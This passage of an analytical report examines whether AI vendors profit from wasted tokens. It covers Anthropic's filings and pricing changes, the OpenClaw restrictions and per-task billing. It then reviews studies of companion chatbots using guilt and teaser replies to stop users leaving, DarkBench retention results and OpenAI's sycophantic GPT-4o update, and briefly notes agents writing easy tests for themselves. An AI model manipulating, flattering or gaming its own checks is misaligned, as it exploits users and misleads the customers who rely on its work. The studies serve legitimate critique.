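Much of that rise came from a shortage of computing. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended filing describes this as costing "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. Because Anthropic had to rent expensive machines to meet extra demand, an extra token cost it more than the 15-cent average suggests. That summer, the company had good reason to want less waste on flat-rate plans, and it had less to gain from waste on metered ones.

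Anthropic's long-term contracts, by contrast, give it a reason to sell more tokens. It has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, and must pay much of this however little its customers use. Sacra puts the amount due in the year after September at $69.8 billion, compared with annualised third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. That incentive should grow as the new data centres open, unless demand fills them as fast as they open.

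Investors may add to the incentive to keep metered use high. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews column on how Anthropic calculates its "run-rate revenue", the annualised figure it gives investors. According to the column, which cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of metered sales by 13 and adds monthly subscription income multiplied by 12. An extra dollar of metered sales in those four weeks therefore adds $13 to the published figure. A company about to sell shares would have a strong reason to avoid any change that cut metered use during that period, even one that customers would have welcomed.

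### Customers who can cut their use

Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, which the company names as a risk. Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to firms that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. According to Sacra, the company had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, less than one quarter's sales.

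Under a minimum spend commitment, wasted tokens raise a customer's bill only when its total usage exceeds the minimum. A firm that commits to $10 million a year but needs only $8 million of tokens can waste another $1 million without raising that year's bill. If it needs $11 million of tokens, it pays for all the waste. Even the first firm can still lose later, because wasted tokens raise the forecast on which it bases its next commitment. Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* advises buyers to question that forecast before they sign.

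Competition has already cost Anthropic money. Kitson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July. Nolan quotes Anthropic's estimate that price cuts and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used more.

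Kitson also gives figures from Vercel, a developer platform that passes requests to many companies' models. Open-weight models processed more than half of its text in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. Some customers evidently move to cheaper models when they can, while many others still pay a premium for Claude. A seller with such a lead has more room to waste tokens before customers leave.

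*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's claim in its S-1 that its newer Opus model cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. This does not necessarily mean that Anthropic helped customers use fewer tokens, because prices also fell. Opus 5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, while Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. The price of reading from the cache also fell from a tenth of the input price to a twentieth. The table applies both price lists to the same tokens from the thirty-turn session used earlier.

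| Part of the session | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing new text in the cache | $0.488 | $0.390 |
| Rereading cached text | $0.696 | $0.278 |
| Output | $0.375 | $0.300 |
| Total | $1.559 | $0.968 |

The price changes alone cut the cost by 38%. Real tasks have a different mix of tokens, and Opus 5.5 may also need fewer tokens, but the 40% figure is not evidence that it does.

Lower prices can also benefit the seller if customers respond by using many more tokens. Rolfes cited Vercel's figures for July, when the average token price fell by 13.6%, the number of tokens rose by 59% and total spending rose by 37%.

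OpenAI has published nothing as detailed, and Kitson reports that it has postponed its own share sale until 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that companies' concern about cost was "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios. He spoke hours after Anthropic first filed its paperwork, when Anthropic's dependence on business customers was in the news. Altman conceded that AI is expensive, but not that agents use more tokens than they need.

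### From flat rates to metered billing

Vendors were moving more of the cost onto customers while customers worried about their bills. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding budget just got a lot more complicated* (2026), from late April, describes several changes made within a few months. GitHub was moving Copilot to token-based credits, and OpenAI had replaced flat Codex subscriptions with token-based pricing in its Business and Enterprise plans. Cursor and Windsurf, another coding tool, had replaced simple request limits with credits or quotas.

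Anthropic then changed the pricing of its plans for large firms in May. Forrester reports that these plans had cost $40 a month for a standard user and $200 for a premium user, with usage included. The new price was $10 for someone who only needed the Claude app and $20 for someone who needed Claude Code, with every token charged on top. Anthropic also ended the 10% to 15% discounts on token prices that these firms had typically received.

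| Product | Old arrangement | New arrangement | What a longer session does for the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | A session of several hours could cost the user the same as a short question | Credits at listed token prices | Used to cost GitHub money. Now uses up the included credits first, then earns whatever GitHub keeps after paying the lab |
| Codex in business plans | Flat subscription | Token prices | Used to cost OpenAI computing time. Now brings in revenue |
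| Claude plans for large firms | $40 or $200 per user, use included | $10 or $20 per user, plus tokens | Used to cost Anthropic computing time. Now brings in revenue |

The reversal is largest for the two labs. If a developer's agent uses an extra $100 of tokens at list price, serving them costs Anthropic about $15 at its first-half average. Anthropic lost that $15 under the old plan but gains about $85 under the new one. The change matters less to GitHub when it resells another company's model, because much of the $100 goes to the lab.

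For a typical developer, the bill hardly changes. Adding the new $20 seat price to Anthropic's average of $150 to $250 a month for Claude Code gives a total of $170 to $270, compared with $200 for the old premium seat. Someone who uses $30 of tokens now pays $50, while a heavy user with $1,000 of tokens pays $1,020. Forrester's clients still reacted badly and complained that Anthropic hadn't clearly explained what was changing and why.

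Rising costs gave vendors a reason to change their pricing. The cost of serving Copilot customers had nearly doubled since January, according to internal documentation reported by LeadDev. Flat prices had depended on most people using a small part of what they paid for, but agents can work through the night. "People are using the tools in a way we didn’t anticipate," the software developer Trisha Gee told LeadDev.

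Copilot's sessions grew longer while GitHub was still paying for the extra length, so a wish to sell more tokens can't explain that growth. That wish might explain a lack of effort to shorten sessions under the new billing, although customers now see the price of each session and have a reason to complain about it.

### OpenClaw and the limits on rival harnesses

Flat-rate subscribers posed a particular problem for Anthropic when they used its models in third-party software. OpenClaw is an independent harness for personal agents, which can keep working while their owners sleep. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans' allowance in OpenClaw. Subscribers could still use the allowance in Anthropic's own products, including Claude Code, and could run Claude in OpenClaw if they paid for the tokens separately.

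Anthropic said its capacity was limited and that it hadn't built its subscriptions for this kind of use. Critics saw an attempt to lock customers in by making it expensive to leave the company's own harness. A subscriber who preferred OpenClaw now had to pay by the token for work that the same model would do in Claude Code at no extra charge.

Turning away OpenClaw's users, who used a great many tokens, makes sense for a seller that wants more *paid* tokens, but not for one that simply wants people to use more tokens. Suppose a subscriber on a $200 monthly plan runs an agent all month and uses $1,500 of tokens at list price. If serving those tokens costs Anthropic 15% of list price, it spends $225 and loses $25. If the subscriber cancels, switches to metered billing and cuts their use to $300 of tokens, Anthropic makes a $255 profit while serving a fifth as many tokens. If the subscriber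 leaves for a competitor instead, Anthropic still avoids the $25 loss.

The capacity explanation also fits the accounts. By the third quarter, Anthropic was renting billions of dollars' worth of computing at short notice, and subscribers running OpenClaw took up machines that metered customers would have paid to use.

But capacity alone doesn't explain why Anthropic treated rival harnesses differently from its own. A token takes the same computing whichever program requests it, and a Claude Code subscriber who left an agent running all night kept their allowance. Anthropic could instead have tightened the limits for every heavy user. Caching might have been a reason, since a harness that uses the cache badly needs far more computing to process the same conversation, but that would more easily justify charging for cache misses than a rule against a whole class of software.

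In May, Anthropic announced different terms. According to Forrester, automated use would draw on separate monthly credits, which would expire if unused. Customers who ran out would pay normal token prices or wait for the next month. The rule covered independent applications that sign in through Anthropic, as well as Anthropic's own kit for building agents, Claude Code when it runs automatically on GitHub, and the command that runs Claude Code from a script. Since the terms put part of Claude Code under the same rule as its rivals, they are easier to explain by the cost of automation than by a wish to keep people in Claude Code. However, the main allowance still covered interactive use in only one harness, Claude Code.

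The limits on OpenClaw did little to keep the customers from whom Anthropic could profit by wasting tokens. Suppose a developer's monthly work takes $600 of tokens in Claude Code, and an independent harness could do it with 30% fewer. A metered customer gets the same token prices in any harness, so they would save $180 by switching. A developer on a $200 subscription would pay $420 after switching, which gives them a reason to stay with the wasteful harness, but Anthropic bears most of the cost of that waste. The exception is the subscriber who regularly runs out of allowance and buys credits.

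Anthropic also has less to gain from enforcing its rules against customers who pay by the token. Fried reports that, by the company's estimate, 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who broke its policies or terms, which is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some outside experts think much of this is distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on Claude's answers. Removing the customers who broke the rules would cost Anthropic sales, whereas stopping flat-rate use in OpenClaw saved it money. That doesn't show that Anthropic tolerates the violations, which may be harder to detect than an unfamiliar harness.

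Lock-in could take other forms. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that Anthropic might buy software companies, build Claude into their products and shut out other models. So far, some customers have taken steps to depend less on Anthropic. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Cursor has built its own coding model on top of an open-weight one from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Companies like these can change models without asking their users to learn a new tool, so they are harder to lock in than individual subscribers.

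### Paying for finished work

Rolfes expects customers to eventually pay for each completed task, because firms are tired of bills that depend on what their developers do. Anthropic has so far moved away from per-task pricing. Its newest way of selling agents, the hosted service described earlier, charges for running time as well as tokens, so customers also pay more when an agent is slow.

The clearest working example is still Intercom's customer-service agent Fin, which costs customers $0.99 for each conversation it resolves. Suppose Fin handles 100 conversations and resolves 60, and Intercom spends 20 cents on computing for each of the 100. Intercom collects $59.40, spends $20 and keeps $39.40. If waste raised the computing cost to 30 cents a conversation, Intercom would keep only $29.40. Its customers would pay the same, so Intercom has a strong incentive to find and remove waste.

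If Intercom rents the model from a lab, the lab still earns more when Fin uses more tokens. But Intercom runs the same kind of job all day and can compare models, prompts and settings on thousands of conversations. It can therefore notice a 10% increase in token use far more easily than a developer with a few dozen unrelated tasks.

The weak point is still the definition of a resolved conversation, which lets Intercom count some people who gave up. If ten of the 60 gave up, the business using Fin pays $9.90 for customers it has failed to help, and neither company can easily tell which ten they were. Charging per resolution means the seller no longer profits from long conversations, but Intercom could earn more from an agent so tiresome to argue with that customers give up early.

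Coding agents would need a stricter standard for completion, and the obvious ones all have gaps. If payment depends on passing tests, someone has to write tests that catch bad work, and an agent that writes its own can make them easy to pass. Even specialists get such tests wrong, as the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro show. If the customer paid only after accepting the code, they would have a reason to reject work and then use it anyway. The vendor would also have to wait for reviewers who already have more code than they can read, and some faults don't appear until months after approval.

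Payment per result suits work that is repetitive and quick to check, such as converting a thousand files to a new format. For a single unfamiliar bug, the vendor would have to charge enough to cover failed attempts, and the two sides could spend more arguing over whether the bug was fixed than the tokens would have cost.

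## Studies of design for longer use in chat and companion products

Most chatbot users pay a flat fee or nothing, so longer conversations bring the company no direct revenue. They can still make the company money if heavier users are more likely to renew a subscription, buy extras or look at advertisements. Researchers have studied this incentive in companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. A user who says goodbye has clearly finished, so an attempt to prolong the conversation is easy to recognise. It is much harder to tell when a coding agent's useful work ended.

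### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one. An app can detect a farewell and respond before the user leaves.

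The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. Manipulative replies made the user feel guilty, hinted that they would miss something, pressed them to answer, ignored the goodbye or pretended to hold them back.

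| App | Manipulative replies | Shows advertisements | Sells paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The study's main figure, 37.4%, is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. Across all 1,200 replies, the share was 31%.

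Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The researchers included it because they expected it to behave differently, and its score fits the incentive argument. But Chai makes money in the same ways as PolyBuzz and had less than a quarter as many manipulative replies. The incentive alone therefore doesn't explain much of the variation, and one app without it is too few for a reliable comparison.

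The companies may not have written the manipulative replies either. Users create the characters on Character.ai, and the researchers picked popular characters at random from that app and two others. A character that a user wrote as a jealous boyfriend will probably act jealous when someone leaves the chat. The company can still profit from that character, and it controls how prominently the character appears. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior comes from training or from developers' instructions, and whether designers know how common it is.

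### What a manipulative goodbye achieves

To measure the effect of these replies, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each participant then chose a farewell and received one of six replies, five manipulative and one neutral. After that, they could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, which used a slightly different neutral reply, 1,137 people read an exchange that ended with one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

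| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

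The hint worked best, adding about three messages and 82 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues accurately describe its effect as up to 14 times more messages, but the baseline was almost no messages.

The researchers attributed the extra messages mainly to curiosity and anger, and found no significant role for enjoyment or guilt. They read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Longer use is therefore poor evidence that users value the product. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

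The pretended grab and the claim to exist only for the user made people much more inclined to quit, but those who saw the hint were not measurably more inclined to quit than those who saw the neutral reply. A company comparing these replies by time spent and by cancellations would choose the hint on both measures, although the people who received it did not enjoy the conversation more.

The experiments lasted a single session, and the paid participants said goodbye when the software told them to. They show that a chatbot can prolong a conversation by a minute or so, but not that people come back the next day or spend more money.

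### The DarkBench test

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models for dark patterns, which are designs that steer people against their own intentions. The researchers gave 660 prompts, written to provoke six kinds of manipulative behavior, to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three of those models then judged all the answers.

One of the six categories, user retention, covers answers in which the model tries to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. It doesn't measure how long anyone used a chatbot. On average, the judges found this behavior in 77% of the answers to the relevant prompts, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Meta's Llama 3 70B. The prompts were designed to draw out the behavior, and the researchers couldn't test the hidden instructions that companies add to their chat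 products, so the 77% doesn't estimate how often ordinary users encounter it.

The scores don't follow the companies' business models closely. Meta lets people download Llama and run it themselves, yet a Llama model scored highest. Anthropic's four models alone ranged from 41% to 84%. Kran and colleagues conclude that developers explicitly designed some models to favour their own products, but a model's answers can't show what its developers intended. All 14 models are more than two years old, so the results are weak evidence about current products.

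### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A better-documented case shows how a company can make a manipulative product unintentionally. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users found that it flattered them absurdly. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

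According to the post, the model writes answers to a prompt during training, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

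Suppose, as a simplified example, that an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Giving more weight to the users' scores can shift the model from the honest answer to the flattering one.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 | Honesty |
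| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 | Flattery |

The people in this example decide to give users' opinions more weight, which sounds like an improvement, without deciding that the model should flatter people.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who tried it had responded well. The rollout finished on a Friday. On Sunday night the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

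OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week, explains that even desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Neither post discusses how much the company wanted people to return to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. Four employees said the version later released as the update had done well on this measure. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version was too eager to keep conversations going, but the company gave more weight to the test results.

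OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the version the company restored was also flattering. The company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it. A company can therefore keep a trait it dislikes because the trait comes with improvements it wants.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't show how much of the harm the flattery caused. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had earlier followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people in distress may also use chatbots more.

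Other users were attached to GPT-4o and protested when OpenAI planned to retire it in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day. Some complained that its successor had a colder personality.

### Longer use that nobody ordered

The same process can lengthen conversations. A company tests several versions of a product, keeps the one with the best score and starts again from there. If people return more often to a version that talks more, the product will gradually talk more, even if everyone is only trying to make something people like. Ten such changes in a year, each lengthening conversations by 2%, would make them 22% longer in total, though no single change would look like a decision to hold people's attention.

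A company's choice of metric therefore matters more than its staff's intentions. The hint that De Freitas and colleagues studied would do well in a test of time spent, because people stayed longer, even though they didn't enjoy it more. It might not affect whether people return the next day, whereas a flattering model could increase both time spent and return visits.

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. OpenAI says less time in the product often means it worked, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

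Two months later, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. This goal doesn't contradict the August statement, because someone who asks one question a day counts as much towards it as someone who talks for six hours. But how often users came back was also one of the measures on which the flattering GPT-4o had done well, so not targeting time spent doesn't remove the problem.

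Anthropic makes a related commitment in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, by giving people something of value. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so a user who only wants working code needn't learn to write it.

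This standard could apply to an agent's token use, since a customer who knew what the extra tokens achieved might not endorse them. But the passage is about people's attention and wellbeing, and an agent can respect both while reading files it doesn't need. The passage also describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, but it doesn't show which measures the company uses to choose between versions of Claude Code.

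### Offers to continue

ChatGPT's replies have included a mild version of the hint that companion apps use. On March 16, 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". On May 5 it replaced that model with GPT-5.5 Instant, which it said asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions.

These offers can be useful, since someone who asks for a packing list may well want the weather forecast too. A teaser is harder to defend, because it holds back something the model could have included in its answer. OpenAI's release notes don't explain where the phrases came from or how they affected the length of conversations. Training on user approval or training for helpfulness could have produced the phrases.

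The offers could also be hard to turn off. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* describes one user's attempts. Changing the setting that seemed to control the offers didn't stop them, and neither did an instruction not to ask follow-up questions. Telling ChatGPT never to end a response with a question finally worked. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that some users who disliked the offers would have kept getting them.

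The timing counts against a simple financial explanation. OpenAI began testing advertisements on its free and cheapest paid plans on February 9, which gave it a new reason to want longer conversations. Five weeks later, it reduced the teasers. It may have expected annoyed users to leave, or thought the phrases were bad writing.

### Money and attention in agents

The financial case for longer chats depends on keeping customers. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $5 to serve. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months and brings in $150 after serving costs. If longer conversations cut cancellations to 6%, the average stay would be nearly 17 months, and the company would gain as long as the extra conversation cost less than $6 a month per subscriber.

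That reasoning works for a companion because people may grow attached to the conversation itself, but an agent's reading of unneeded files in the background gives the subscriber no reason to stay.

Advertising doesn't make an agent's unneeded work profitable either, because an agent working alone has nobody to show an advertisement to. OpenAI says advertisements help fund the significant infrastructure spending that its free and low-cost plans require. In a chat, each further message costs the company money but may also bring in advertising revenue.

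OpenAI's subscription changes are consistent with these costs. In April 2026 it adjusted the Codex allowance on the $20 plan to support more sessions across the week instead of long, intensive ones on a single day. For a company that charges a flat rate, the ideal subscriber returns often and uses little each time, whether the product is a chatbot or an agent.

In January 2026 OpenAI also shortened the reasoning time of two ChatGPT thinking settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers, and in February it shortened one of them again after further testing. It had also shortened a third setting by mistake, which it corrected after 25 days. These cuts saved computing on flat-rate plans, but users' preference for faster answers explains the deliberate ones equally well. The deliberate cuts also show that product tests can favour fewer tokens, because people notice delays.

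### Bills and unattended work

A chat continues only if the user types another message, and the companion apps used guilt and curiosity to get users to do so. An agent can use another million tokens without persuading anyone, so the companion studies are poor evidence of what wasteful agents would look like.

An agent's offer to do more work is the closest parallel, but accepting it has a price that a chat subscriber never sees. Suppose the agent offered to write extra tests at the end of the earlier thirty-turn session, when the conversation had reached 78,000 tokens. If the user replied "yes", that turn would cost about 6 cents at the illustrative prices, before most of the new work had begun. Under metered billing, the vendor would earn money from the offer, though the user might also be glad to have the tests.

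Unlike most chat users, firms that pay by the token can check their bills, but the companion experiments suggest that this may not protect them from waste that is hard to recognise. The tactics that people most easily recognised as manipulative did the most harm to the company, while the subtle hint did none. Similarly, a firm may object to an agent that repeats the same command forty times but accept one that always runs the full set of tests, because this looks diligent even when a smaller set would have been enough.

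Unattended work weakens the protection further. *Claude's Constitution* notes that businesses that build on Claude often don't monitor conversations as they happen, and that some automated processes have no human user. Since May 2026, Codex users have been able to set a goal and let the agent keep working towards it, in some cases while their computer is locked. Subscribers can also choose to buy more credits automatically when their balance runs low. This is convenient during a long job, but it removes a point at which they might have asked whether the job was worth continuing.

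OpenAI's statement about time spent offers little reassurance about wasted tokens, because a company could meet its commitment on attention and still sell a great deal of unnecessary computing. OpenAI gave agents as an example of how ChatGPT can help people when they aren't in the app. An agent that works for six hours while its user sleeps adds almost nothing to the time the user spends in the product, however many tokens it uses.

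Product tests could increase an agent's token use in the same unplanned way that they made GPT-4o flattering. Suppose a vendor compares two versions of a harness by the share of tasks they complete. One completes 80% at $1.00 per attempt, and the other completes 81% at $1.30. The second wins, although it costs $1.60 per completed task instead of $1.25. It would win by more if the vendor compared revenue. If the vendor measured only how many users came back, it might find no difference, because few would notice 30 cents. The first would win only if the test counted the customer's cost.
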